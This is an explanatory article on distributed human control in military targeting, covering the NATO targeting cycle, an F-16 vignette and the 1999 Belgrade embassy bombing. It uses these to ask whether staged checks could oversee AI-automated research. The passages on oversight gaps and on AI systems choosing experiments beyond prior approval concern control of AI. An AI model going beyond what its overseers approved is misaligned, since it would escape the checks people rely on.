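# Can control spread across stages, as in military targeting, work for oversight of automated research?

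## Distributed control in targeting and what it would mean for research

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, or to affect by other means, and decide how to do it. In Western militaries, diplomats approve categories of target, intelligence analysts build files on particular buildings and units, lawyers read the files, a commander approves a list, and a pilot flies the mission. Together they exercise distributed control, meaning that several people act at several stages of a process and no single person makes the whole decision.

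Some writers on autonomous weapons hold that it is through this arrangement that humans really control the use of force. It could also be a model for overseeing research that AI systems largely carry out. No one person can follow every experiment in such research, but funders, institutions, reviewers and publishers each make some of the decisions about it. Whether those decisions amount to control depends on what each party knows and can do.

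### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy, coined the phrase in 2013. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set out the idea. The British government had promised Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. But its own Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal.

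Article 36 replied that "human control" on its own excluded nothing, since a human always sets some parameters of a mission. It wanted meaningful control over each individual attack and named some minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. An operator has to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the result. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control has to amount to more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

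Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep informed and effective influence over critical decisions. Exactly what this requires is still disputed. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. That left it unclear whether humans should control the weapon system, its critical functions or the attack.

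The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) has since changed the term again, provisionally settling on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its *Rolling text* (2025). The accompanying measures include a responsible chain of command, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), objected that the draft did not make clear that a lack of such control warrants a prohibition. It also wanted to restore a deleted line requiring that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. The November 2026 talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The 128 countries involved will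 keep talking until 2028, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

Heather Roff, who began working with Moyes on the concept in 2014, argued in *Magnifying human confusion*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that the control in question consists of processes and rules that humans create and govern. She thinks much of this argument misreads the concept by picturing an operator at a console. Nobody, she wrote, has ever had physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether a sling or a nuclear weapon. Insisting that a person fire the weapon can even favour a worse one, such as an unguided mortar over a more accurate system that needs no one to fire it. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, took a similar view from the military side, arguing that people exercise control throughout the targeting process. The experts' draft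 of 2025 also calls for human judgement and control across a weapon's life cycle.

But the process view has a weakness, which Article 36 identified in 2013. It warned that control stops being meaningful once a system carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration of the target and its surroundings. Careful planning on Monday does not establish who will be in the building on Thursday. The original proposal also addressed the stages before the trigger, since its information requirement covered planners too. It remains unclear how much of the final decision can be made in those earlier stages.

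### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the repeated military process that runs from setting objectives through target development, choice of means, approval and execution to assessment. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases. Other doctrines have a different number of phases, but the steps are much the same. Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, made up of the member states' representatives, must decide on military intervention. It then issues political guidance and approves target sets, which are broad classes such as air defences or military supplies. After that, the central figure is the joint force commander, who runs the campaign.

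1. Commander's intent, objectives and guidance: the joint force commander turns the Council's guidance into military objectives and sets the limits within which everyone else will work.
2. Target development: intelligence and operations staff research possible targets, and a validation board, with the commander or a delegate in the chair, decides which of them go on the target list.
3. Capabilities analysis: specialists match each target to a suitable means, lethal or otherwise, estimate the side effects, and make a recommendation to the commander.
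4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment: the commander approves or drops targets, ranks them, and assigns them to the air, land, maritime or special operations forces, for whom the list is a formal order.
5. Mission planning and execution: the commanders of those forces decide the details of each mission, and the people carrying it out should cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected civilian harm looks excessive.
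6. Assessment: intelligence and operations staff judge what the attack achieved and whom it harmed, and the commander decides on their advice whether to attack again.

In practice, the phases overlap and run backwards, and in phase 5 the planners of each mission go through the first four again in finer detail. Nobody releases a weapon before phase 5, but much of the labour comes earlier. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

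### Validation, damage estimates, legal review and rules of engagement

Target validation checks, before approval, that a proposed target matches its file and that the force may lawfully attack it. Operations staff lead it. They ask whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if the force left it alone. They are also supposed to check that the sources behind the file are accurate and credible.

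Ekelhof describes a separate step before this, called vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence is correct and whether the target performs the function that analysts ascribe to it. NATO removed vetting from its 2021 doctrine on the ground that it is a national responsibility, but kept a quality control by the intelligence staff, who pass their findings to the validators. The people who validate a target therefore depend heavily on other people's reading of the evidence. The no-strike list, a register of objects that law or policy protects from attack, depends on such readings too, because it can protect a hospital only if somebody has identified the hospital and added it to the list.

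Collateral damage estimation approximates the unintended casualties and damage that an attack may cause. NATO uses the American method. Certified analysts consider the target's location and its distance from anything non-military, then model how the weapon, method of attack and timing would change the result. The commander uses the estimate to judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. NATO states explicitly that the method aids the commander's judgement and does not replace it. The estimate also takes the target's identity as given, so modelling the blast accurately does not correct a mistake about which building to strike.

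Legal advisers should take part from the beginning, and they can ask for more intelligence when a file leaves them unsure. They advise the commander, who remains responsible. Besides proportionality, they consider distinction (attacks may go only against military objectives and combatants) and precautions (planners must do what is feasible to spare civilians). Even members of one alliance can disagree about the law. Under NATO's text, a normally civilian object is presumed not to be contributing to military action if there is doubt. The United States entered a reservation denying that any such legal presumption exists. Two lawyers in one coalition headquarters could therefore read the same doubtful file differently while each followed their own government's position.

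Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against what soldiers may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for American military lawyers, quotes the official US definition, which covers both starting and continuing a combat engagement. Commanders may make targeting guidance stricter than the law requires but never looser. Unlike a board or a review, rules of engagement bind the planner and the pilot alike without a meeting or a signature. Outsiders seldom get to read them. The standing US rules are secret, and Article 36 noted that Britain keeps its own confidential.

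### How much time there is

These steps take time, and the time available separates two kinds of targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff check and validate targets they already know about, and the force then attacks on a schedule or holds a plan ready until someone calls for it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear unexpectedly or that staff located too late for deliberate targeting, and it usually happens within the current 24-hour period. Staff must still develop, validate and prioritize an unexpected target in whatever time is left. NATO accepts that commanders may have to take a higher risk in the most urgent cases.

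The contrast with proper preparation is large. Studying how an adversary's whole target system fits together can take many months, and Ekelhof warned that a force which begins a war unprepared might run out of prepared targets within days or weeks, after which it mostly reacts to events. A diagram of the stages would look the same in both situations, while the hours behind each box would be very different. (Self-defence falls outside the cycle altogether.)

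### Automated research and a proposed parallel

Automated research is research in which AI systems do most of the proposing, running, analysing or writing up of studies. The best-described example is the development of AI itself, which the leading companies openly aim to automate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from using a model to suggest hypotheses to having teams of AI systems carry out all four steps.

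Chan and colleagues also define oversight as the extent to which people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Even a company with enough qualified staff may leave this gap open to save money or time.

Automation could narrow or widen the gap. AI systems leave extensive logs, people can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human colleagues, and researchers who no longer write code have more time for checking. But the systems also produce more experiments and decisions per day, companies may keep fewer researchers, and those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to spot mistakes.

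The four activities all take place within the research itself. Institutions control the funding and publication around it, and the comparison with targeting looks most natural there. A stage here is a point in a process at which someone can approve, change or stop the work, as when a funder reads an annual report and may respond to it. A gate is a stage at which work cannot continue until a stated condition is met, as when the funder withholds the next payment until a safety committee has signed.

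| Research | Targeting | What someone could decide there |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Objectives and guidance | Whether to pay for the work, and on what conditions |
| Scoping | Target development and constraints, including rules of engagement | Which questions, methods and tools to allow |
| Review | Target validation and legal review | Whether the plan or the result is sound and within the rules |
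| Publication or release | Execution | Whether to let the paper, data or model out |

The table is a proposal to be tested, and it rests on assumptions that could well fail. In targeting, the dangerous act comes late, in phase 5. A hazardous experiment can do its damage while it is running, long before publication, and the table has no row for that stage. It also has no row for assessment, though researchers do correct and retract papers. Finally, a joint force commander can halt the whole military process, whereas a funder, a university and a journal have no common superior.

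### Four conditions for an effective check

A long list of stages can look like more control than it provides. In this reference, an effective check is a stage that has the information it needs, the authority to stop or change the work, enough time, and independence from the other checks. Each case is tested by whether its stages met these four conditions and so could have changed the outcome. Both the term and the test are this reference's own.

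Information means the facts that would have revealed the problem, which the file may not contain. Authority can be split between people. A legal adviser cannot call off a strike, but the commander who hears the advice can, so the two together may form one working check. Dynamic targeting reduces the time available for review, and a large volume of AI-written work could do the same by leaving each reviewer a few minutes per item.

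Independence is the hardest to see from outside. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one error in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss about one error in a thousand. If all three consult the same database and the error is in that database, the second and third reviewers add almost nothing. A shared error is a mistake in data or assumptions that several checks rely on, so all of them miss it.

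A stage can meet all four conditions and the person there can still make a bad decision. That is a failure of judgement, and it needs a different remedy from a stage where the person had no real chance to exercise control. The four conditions leave out accountability, which Article 36 included among its requirements, because a commander can be answerable for a strike that nobody in the headquarters had the means to recognise as a mistake. A signature is also weak evidence that a stage meets the conditions. It proves that somebody had the formal power to approve, but not what that person knew, how long they had, or whether they were looking at anything the previous signatory had not already seen.

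## A planned F-16 strike: control spread across an organisation

Ekelhof's main example of distributed control is a mission on which nothing goes wrong. She described it in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which does not treat its contributors' views as its own. An F-16 pilot has orders to attack a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by GPS to set coordinates. It is night, with heavy rain and cloud covering most or all of the sky. The mission is a vignette rather than a record of a particular strike, but Ekelhof presents it as routine. Because the attack is deliberate, headquarters staff have validated the target and a commander has approved it before take-off.

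### What the pilot knows and does

At the briefing, the pilot receives a target package. It contains everything the staff know about the compound, its coordinates, and the exact point the bombs should hit. It also includes the recommended number and type of weapons, a weather forecast, and an estimate of collateral damage, which is low in this case as long as the pilot follows the precautions that planners have already chosen.

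Many pilots get less information. On a dynamic mission, a pilot may take off knowing only which area to patrol and when, and then receive the minimum needed to hit a target that has just appeared. Some of these pilots never learn what kind of target they attacked or why it was chosen.

Once in the air, the pilot works through a sequence called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Armed forces use it mainly for dynamic targets, but Ekelhof applies it to this planned strike because conditions can change on planned missions too.

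| Step | Usual purpose | On this night |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Locate the target | The pilot flies to where the bombs can reach the programmed coordinates |
| Fix | Point the sensors at the target and identify it | The pilot will typically not see the compound, and relies on the aircraft, the bombs' guidance and the earlier validation |
| Track | Keep the identification up to date | The compound cannot move, so the pilot goes on navigating |
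| Target | Consider law, policy, collateral damage and the risk to friendly forces | Headquarters has already done this; the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the course, angle and speed of impact |
| Engage | Attack | A computer suggests the best moment, and the pilot presses the release switch |
| Assess | Judge the damage | The pilot can report little beyond whether the bombs hit, and others have to find out the rest |

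After release, the bombs calculate their position from satellite signals and steer towards the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse whether the attack is legal, but trusts that superiors have done both properly.

Commanders also decide in advance who may give final permission to attack. If they expect little collateral damage and the pilot cannot see the target, they often let the pilot release the bombs without calling in for approval. This removes the last conversation in which someone else might raise a doubt, and a pilot who cannot see the target has no way of raising one alone.

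### Why Ekelhof looks at the organisation

This mission has two obvious interpretations. In one, the pilot presses a switch when a computer suggests it, which Article 36 said would not count as control. In the other, the pilot makes a real decision, because they know what the weapon does and what the target is, and have been told enough to act lawfully.

Ekelhof thinks both readings may answer the wrong question. She would ask how the military organisation as a whole can, or cannot, ensure control over the critical decisions. People other than the pilot set the objective, picked the compound, chose the bombs and judged the likely harm to civilians. Some of them were not thinking about weapons, since staff often approve a target before anyone has considered how to attack it. On a dynamic mission the pilot may do much more to keep the attack lawful, but in every case several people share control.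 Ekelhof would keep "meaningful human control" as a possible threshold for acceptable conduct, provided it covers the whole process. She drew much the same conclusion in a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*.

Ekelhof's evidence comes mostly from talking to practitioners and watching them work. She interviewed or spoke with more than 50 of them, took targeting courses, and attended exercises and war games. The practitioners were of several nationalities and included targeting specialists, pilots and other operators, planners, intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers. Little has been published about what aircrew do at this level, so the details of the F-16 mission come mainly from interviews.

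Ekelhof's account is good evidence of how the work is divided. Readers could not learn from doctrine alone that a pilot on such a night typically skips the visual check. The account is much weaker evidence of how well the arrangement works. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research, the defence ministry cleared it for publication, and the interviewees are anonymous. More importantly, Ekelhof gives no figures on how often a validation board rejects a target or how many of the rejected targets were mistakes.

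### Evidence from other work on targeting

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already made a similar legal argument. Roorda argued that no rule requires a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians or weigh proportionality by itself, though critics of autonomous weapons often say it would have to. The law applies to the effects of an attack, and humans decide when and where to use a weapon with known limits. A system that can barely tell a tank from a lorry may be lawful in a place with no lorries.

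Unlike Ekelhof, though, Roorda keeps one decision at the centre. Every attack has a point of no return, after which nobody can influence its direct effects. For a sniper it is the pull of the trigger. If operators can redirect a cruise missile in flight, it comes some time after launch, and if a system hunts for tanks on its own, it comes when someone launches the system. The person at that point needs to know:

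- the situation at that moment;
- how the weapon will behave;
- what could change before it takes effect;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the law and the orders require.

Anyone who is not convinced should wait or cancel. Planners can make the judgement easier by shrinking the area, shortening the mission or gathering more intelligence.

On the F-16 mission, the point of no return comes when the pilot presses the switch. The pilot knows the weapon and the orders, but relies solely on the target package for the state of the compound, recent changes and the quality of the intelligence. Roorda describes the person at this point as the last one able to verify that the effects will be acceptable, but Ekelhof's pilot has almost no means of verifying this.

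The most useful evidence from real wars comes from CNA (2018), a report by an American research organisation that has long studied military operations. It found that about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which troops attacked civilians they had mistaken for fighters. From 2009 the NATO-led force there moved some of the work of protecting civilians to earlier stages. Planners paid more attention to the risk to civilians and placed snipers where they would reduce the need for heavy weapons. Intelligence units studied normal civilian activity so that troops would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own troops. The force introduced these measures together with new guidance and training, so it is hard to say how much each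 contributed. Still, this is evidence that people can reduce civilian casualties through work done well before anyone fires.

CNA makes the same point with an accident. In April 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in Iraq mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. A crew in an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but the battery's system had not matched that report to its own radar track. CNA lists several earlier points where people could have exercised control. For example, the military decided not to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the operators failed to check the information they had.

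Spreading the work can also make things worse. One study that CNA cites found that drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft. This was surprising, because drones carry good cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames the way forces used them, particularly a complicated chain of command and information that stayed inside separate units. (The figure applies only to that period and setting.)

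A strike in Uruzgan province in February 2010 shows how this can happen. A drone crew followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours while imagery analysts elsewhere studied the video. The analysts told the crew that children were present, but they could not speak to the troops on the ground, who had to make the decision. The crew's descriptions to those troops were generally more aggressive than the analysts' own, and the troops never learned that analysts had reported children. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties, and stopped only when the pilots saw people running away in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear. Before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, information also failed to reach the people making the decision.

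UNIDIR has drawn the general idea as an iceberg, with the use of the weapon as the visible tip. A recent series in the journal *International Law Studies* extends the idea back to the people who build the weapon. According to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the series divides human judgement among three groups. Developers choose the training data and design the operators' screens. Commanders decide whether to use the system, and limit where, for how long and against what. Operators guide the system, watch it and stop it if necessary, but they get tired, have too much to follow and tend to trust the machine, so in some ways they have the least control of the three.

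According to the series, dividing judgement over a whole life cycle also makes it easy to assume that there is human control at some stage when in practice there may be none. If no lawyer takes part in the design, for example, engineers end up settling legal questions through technical choices. The remedy in the Just Security summary is for states to specify who exercises judgement, when and where.

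### Objections

A critic of autonomous weapons could accept everything Ekelhof says about the pilot and conclude that air forces already have too little human control. Campaigners usually talk about *keeping* such control, which assumes that it exists today. If it does not, current practice is a poor standard for future weapons, and perhaps pilots should have to see what they are bombing.

One reply is that people did control this attack, but at an earlier stage. People can also misidentify a target they see. In Kunar province in 2011, American soldiers watched four girls cutting grass with sickles on a ridge and mistook them for men preparing a fighting position, one of them with a weapon. The attack killed one girl and wounded others. So a rule that pilots must see the target would not prevent every mistake, and it would rule out some attacks that careful planners had good reason to approve.

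The last look still has some value. In Uruzgan the helicopter pilots noticed the mistake and stopped firing, which nobody could have done on the cloudy night.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini object to relying on planning alone. They think humans have three jobs in an attack: to step in when a weapon goes wrong, to be the people a court can hold responsible, and to make sure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death. They distinguish five levels of control, from a human selecting the target and starting the attack to a program doing both after someone has switched it on. They would require one of the top two levels by default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

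The Dutch government, by contrast, has held that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini see some merit in this view for targets that planners have mapped with reasonable certainty. Control at the planning stage helps little with targets that appear unexpectedly, and relying on it would let a weapon search for hours while civilians move into the area.

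The F-16 mission seems to pass their test, because people selected the compound and a pilot started the attack. Their objection mostly concerns the step from this mission to weapons that choose their own targets. But even where they would let a program handle planned targets, they want an operator to confirm that nothing has changed that could make the attack unlawful. Ekelhof's pilot cannot confirm this, and Ekelhof mentions no one else who does.

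A more precise version of this worry comes from Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts:

1. gathering information about the target;
2. assessing how reliable the information is;
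3. deciding whether the target is legally a military objective;
4. confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that all this work was about.

No single stage of the targeting cycle covers all four. A validation board judges the target as described in a file, perhaps weeks before the attack, and someone still has to identify the real object it describes.

With an autonomous weapon, that last part cannot happen before launch. Sari's simpler example is the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives at a match. Its operators can decide beforehand that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets, but they cannot verify the particular radar before launch because nobody has selected one yet. This is a difficulty for Roorda, who expects the person launching such a system to be satisfied at launch that the results will be lawful.

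Roorda could reply that he asks only for a well-founded prediction, which may be very good in a small area with few civilians. Sari's argument also supports human control less than it first appears to. It shows that planning leaves part of the verification undone, but not that a human must finish it. Sari thinks a machine may do so if it is good enough, and he rejects the ICRC's position that humans must make all the legal assessments before activation.

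That matters for the F-16 as well, although the gap is smaller because people have chosen a specific compound. The duty to verify the target continues until the attack, and Sari points out that the Danish and Norwegian military manuals do not treat a target's place on an approved list as sufficient. In Ekelhof's example, insurgents use a hospital as a command centre, but a week later they may have left and local people may have started to return, so a bomb that hit the planned coordinates would hit the wrong target.

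The last objection is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. After a bad strike, everyone involved could have a true excuse: the pilot relied on the validation board, the board relied on the analysts, the analysts never ordered an attack, and the commander signed what the staff had prepared.

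Thompson preferred to ask what each person caused and how far they acted voluntarily. He rejected the usual solutions, which put the responsibility on the hierarchy or on the group as a whole, but he did not conclude that nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also thought that philosophers had been too quick to find cases in which no individual is responsible. In later work, they distinguished a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it.

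The F-16 mission looks like the second kind. An analyst can answer for the identification, a commander for the approval and the pilot for the release. According to Sari, British military doctrine makes a person's responsibility for precautions depend on whether they have any discretion in how the attack is carried out, so this pilot would have rather little responsibility for them. Allocating blame correctly would require records of what each person knew, and it would happen only after the strike. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, warned that involving many people makes failures harder to investigate and correct, though he thought the problem could be mitigated.

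### Whether the spread is enough

Ekelhof's descriptive claim holds up well. In planned NATO-style attacks, many people make the important decisions, and most of them do so before the pilot takes off. The objections don't undermine this description, and Sari reaches a similar one from doctrine and law.

The claim that this spread provides *enough* control is a separate, normative one. Ekelhof asks how an organisation can or cannot ensure control, and she acknowledges that involving so many people creates more chances to check and also more chances to make mistakes. She does not present the F-16 example as proof that the system works. Nothing goes wrong in it, so it cannot show at which stage someone would have noticed a problem.

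To test this, suppose the analysts have misidentified the compound, which is really a clinic. Several stages could catch the mistake. The staff who vet the intelligence might find a source that contradicts the file, a legal adviser might ask for more evidence, and the validation board has the authority to stop the strike and, on a planned mission, probably the time. These checks work only if at least one of them looks beyond the analysts' file, and they fail if all of them consult the same faulty database, as reviewers did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The pilot can decline to release the bombs but has no information that would give a reason to.

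Suppose instead that the file was correct, but families moved into the compound two days after validation. The early stages cannot catch this unless someone repeats them. Otherwise, someone would have to be watching the compound that night or reviewing fresh intelligence, and have a way to reach the cockpit. The example includes no such person, and the low damage estimate may have removed the call for approval. The mission as described may therefore have no effective check against this mistake.

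Research done by AI systems is exposed to both kinds of mistake, and probably more to the second. A funder or safety committee can approve a project before it starts, but the system may choose many of the experiments later, just as a Harpy selects a particular radar only after operators launch it. Early approval can still rule out whole classes of work. For the rest, either someone has to review the experiments as they come up, or the system has to reliably stop when it reaches one that the approval did not cover.

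## The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999: reviews that shared one error

A mistake like the imagined one about the clinic happened in Belgrade. Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five JDAMs on what its crew believed was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), a Yugoslav agency that bought military equipment. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 embassy staff. Like Ekelhof's F-16 mission, this was a deliberate strike on fixed coordinates at night. It came about three weeks after the work to locate the target.

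That July George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the bombing to the House intelligence committee. Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, listed three failures:

1. The technique for locating the FDSP headquarters was severely flawed.
2. None of the military or intelligence databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location.
3. Nobody in the review process detected either mistake.

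### From a street address to coordinates

The CIA had probably the right street address for the FDSP, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but the bombs needed coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the FDSP or had the embassy in the right place. The 1997 map showed an unnamed building on the embassy's actual site.

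Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state who went to Beijing to explain the bombing, described the map work in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). The officer started from two hotels and a party headquarters with known addresses, about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti, drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard, and assumed that the house numbers there would match. This works only if parallel streets share one numbering sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Some of those assumptions were false, and the real FDSP headquarters was about 300 metres from the building the officer picked.

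The US military teaches this kind of technique for finding distant points on the ground, where an approximate position may be enough. The officer's guess might have done little harm if everyone had known it was a guess, but the target package contained no warning about the location and no description of the method. Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre, who testified alongside Tenet, said in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had indicated how the analyst found it.

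### What the reviewers checked

The embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, but the databases still placed it at its old address some four miles away. In a message to his staff (CIA, 1999), Tenet named the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) and the US European Command. Pickering told the Chinese government that the target and no-strike databases "were not independently constructed", so they repeated the outdated address and did not serve as separate checks.

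The correct address was easy to find. American officials had visited the new embassy, and both the phone book and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Analysts kept these mainly as lists of things to attack, and embassies had low priority.

| Check | What people examined | Why the mistake survived |
|---|---|---|
| Three meetings at the CIA | The proposal to attack the FDSP | Nobody presented or questioned the method of locating it |
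| Coordinate check at European Command | The target sheet, against what a NIMA analyst had put in the database | The comparison was circular |
| No-strike check | Protected sites near the coordinates | The lists had the embassy four miles away |
| Satellite images | Markings on the building and its surroundings | Analysts saw no flag or seal, and expected an office building |
| Pentagon review | Much the same matters as the review in Europe | It found nothing different |
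| Bomber crew | The mission they had received | They could not recognise an embassy at night from their altitude |

The package also took an unusual route. The CIA had never assembled a complete target package on its own, and it had no written procedure for doing so. Staff sent this one to the Pentagon and to the CIA's representative at European Command at the same time. Several intelligence agencies are supposed to evaluate targets developed in Washington, but that did not happen here. At Tenet's hearing, Hamre said that a package that looked complete came forward from the field, and people took it at face value.

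The New York Times investigated the bombing the following year, and the American media-watch group FAIR summarised the findings in *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*. The target came from a small CIA office that dealt with weapons proliferation and had no targeting experience. An analyst there filled in a Pentagon targeting form, which made the proposal look more advanced than it was. France's chief of defence staff said he had not objected because he had been told the target was an arms storage facility, so his consent rested on the same error as everyone else's.

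Reviewers asked careful questions about whether the FDSP was a legitimate target, what destroying it would achieve and how to limit the damage. They chose to strike at midnight partly because a nearby athletic facility would be empty. But Hamre explained that people approving a target normally assumed someone had already located it correctly. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), a reporter asked whether anyone went back to check that the coordinates matched the address. One official replied that in retrospect there should have been such a process, while another insisted that staff checked both the coordinates and the no-strike list. Both answers could be true, because the coordinate check compared two records that came from the same identification.

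Tenet told the committee that "everybody assumed someone else would validate it", and that he would have approved the package himself. This is a separate problem from the shared data. Reviewers who know that several more reviews will follow may be less careful, so adding a stage could weaken the existing ones.

Of the four conditions for an effective check, the reviewers had authority and probably enough time. They lacked information about how the officer had found the building, and had no sources independent of the CIA's identification and the outdated databases.

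Tenet thought that accurate databases would have exposed the mistake. That seems right for this building, but only because it was an embassy. If the officer had picked an ordinary office block instead, it would not have been on any no-strike list, and the bombing could still have gone ahead, because no review in the formal process tested whether the building was the FDSP.

### The officer who had doubts

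One intelligence officer suspected that something was wrong. According to Tenet, the officer had no role in targeting and heard about the nomination by chance. He remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the FDSP a block away.

On 4 May, he called an officer at the task force headquarters in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his view, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course. He did not yet know that the building was on the target list. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the attack was planned for that night. He could not reach his first contact, and by the time he spoke to someone else in Naples, the bomber was on its way.

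The people involved remember that last call differently. Those in Europe thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate FDSP target. According to FAIR's account of the New York Times investigation, he had already raised doubts eight days before the bombing, when he called an official at NIMA. That official tried and failed to arrange a meeting between him and the officer who had chosen the building. The officers in Naples said he had not made his questions sound serious enough to take the target off the list.

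Hamre told the hearing that the headquarters in Naples had the authority to stop the strike, and that senior officers had held back other strikes when late information raised a problem. But an officer in the United States had the independent information, and the people in Naples did not understand his warning as a reason to stop. He never suspected that the building was an embassy, only that it was the wrong building, but that would have been enough reason to stop the strike.

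Congressman Julian Dixon rightly pointed out that even if the officer had stopped the bombing, it would not have shown that the system worked. The officer found out by luck, and a review process can't rely on a colleague happening to remember the right street. But it could reasonably give such a colleague a known person to call and require that person to settle the question before the attack. The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reports that the CIA later dismissed one employee and disciplined six others, while Tenet praised the officer who had raised the concern.

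### Whether the official account is reliable

Tenet, Hamre and Pickering agree on almost everything, but Hamre said that he and Pickering had worked from the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. A committee of the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed the bombing and recommended against a criminal investigation. Its report repeats much of the American explanation, sometimes nearly word for word. The committee relied mainly on public documents and did not speak to anyone who had directed or carried out the air campaign, so its report adds little independent confirmation.

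China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. Its government called Pickering's explanation "unconvincing", according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken cited unnamed NATO sources who alleged that the United States had attacked the embassy deliberately because it was transmitting Yugoslav army signals. The New York Times interviewed more than 30 officials and found no evidence of this, although most of them were also anonymous. A mistake is the better explanation on the published evidence. If the attack was deliberate, we can learn little from it about how reviews fail.

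### One misidentified target in about 900

Hamre also gave the best argument in the system's defence. Allied forces attacked more than 900 targets in over 9,300 strike sorties, and the embassy was the only one misidentified during target development. By his reckoning, the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9 percent of them.

This is evidence that wrong buildings seldom got through the whole process, even though commanders were pressing for more targets. The checks evidently had some effect, since officials at the U.S. Department of Defense briefing said that staff regularly dropped targets because of cross-checks, although the officials gave no number.

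The figure isn't enough to judge how well the reviews caught mistakes, because nobody reported how many mistakes there were to catch. There would be one wrong target in 900 if analysts made one error and the reviewers missed it, or if analysts made 100 errors and the reviewers caught 99.

The 900 targets were also not equally difficult. Hamre said that an oil refinery or a railway yard is relatively easy to locate, while an office building in a major city is dramatically harder. The failure rate for office buildings must therefore have been higher than one in 900, but he did not say how many of the targets were office buildings. This package, which identified the wrong building, was the only target nomination the CIA made in the campaign.

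Finally, the count was provisional, because investigators had not yet established whether human error or mechanical failure caused 14 of the 30 cases of unintended damage that Hamre listed. The count may also have missed mistakes that were less noticeable than a bombed embassy, such as a mistaken attack on an empty warehouse.

### Layers of defence and the arithmetic of shared errors

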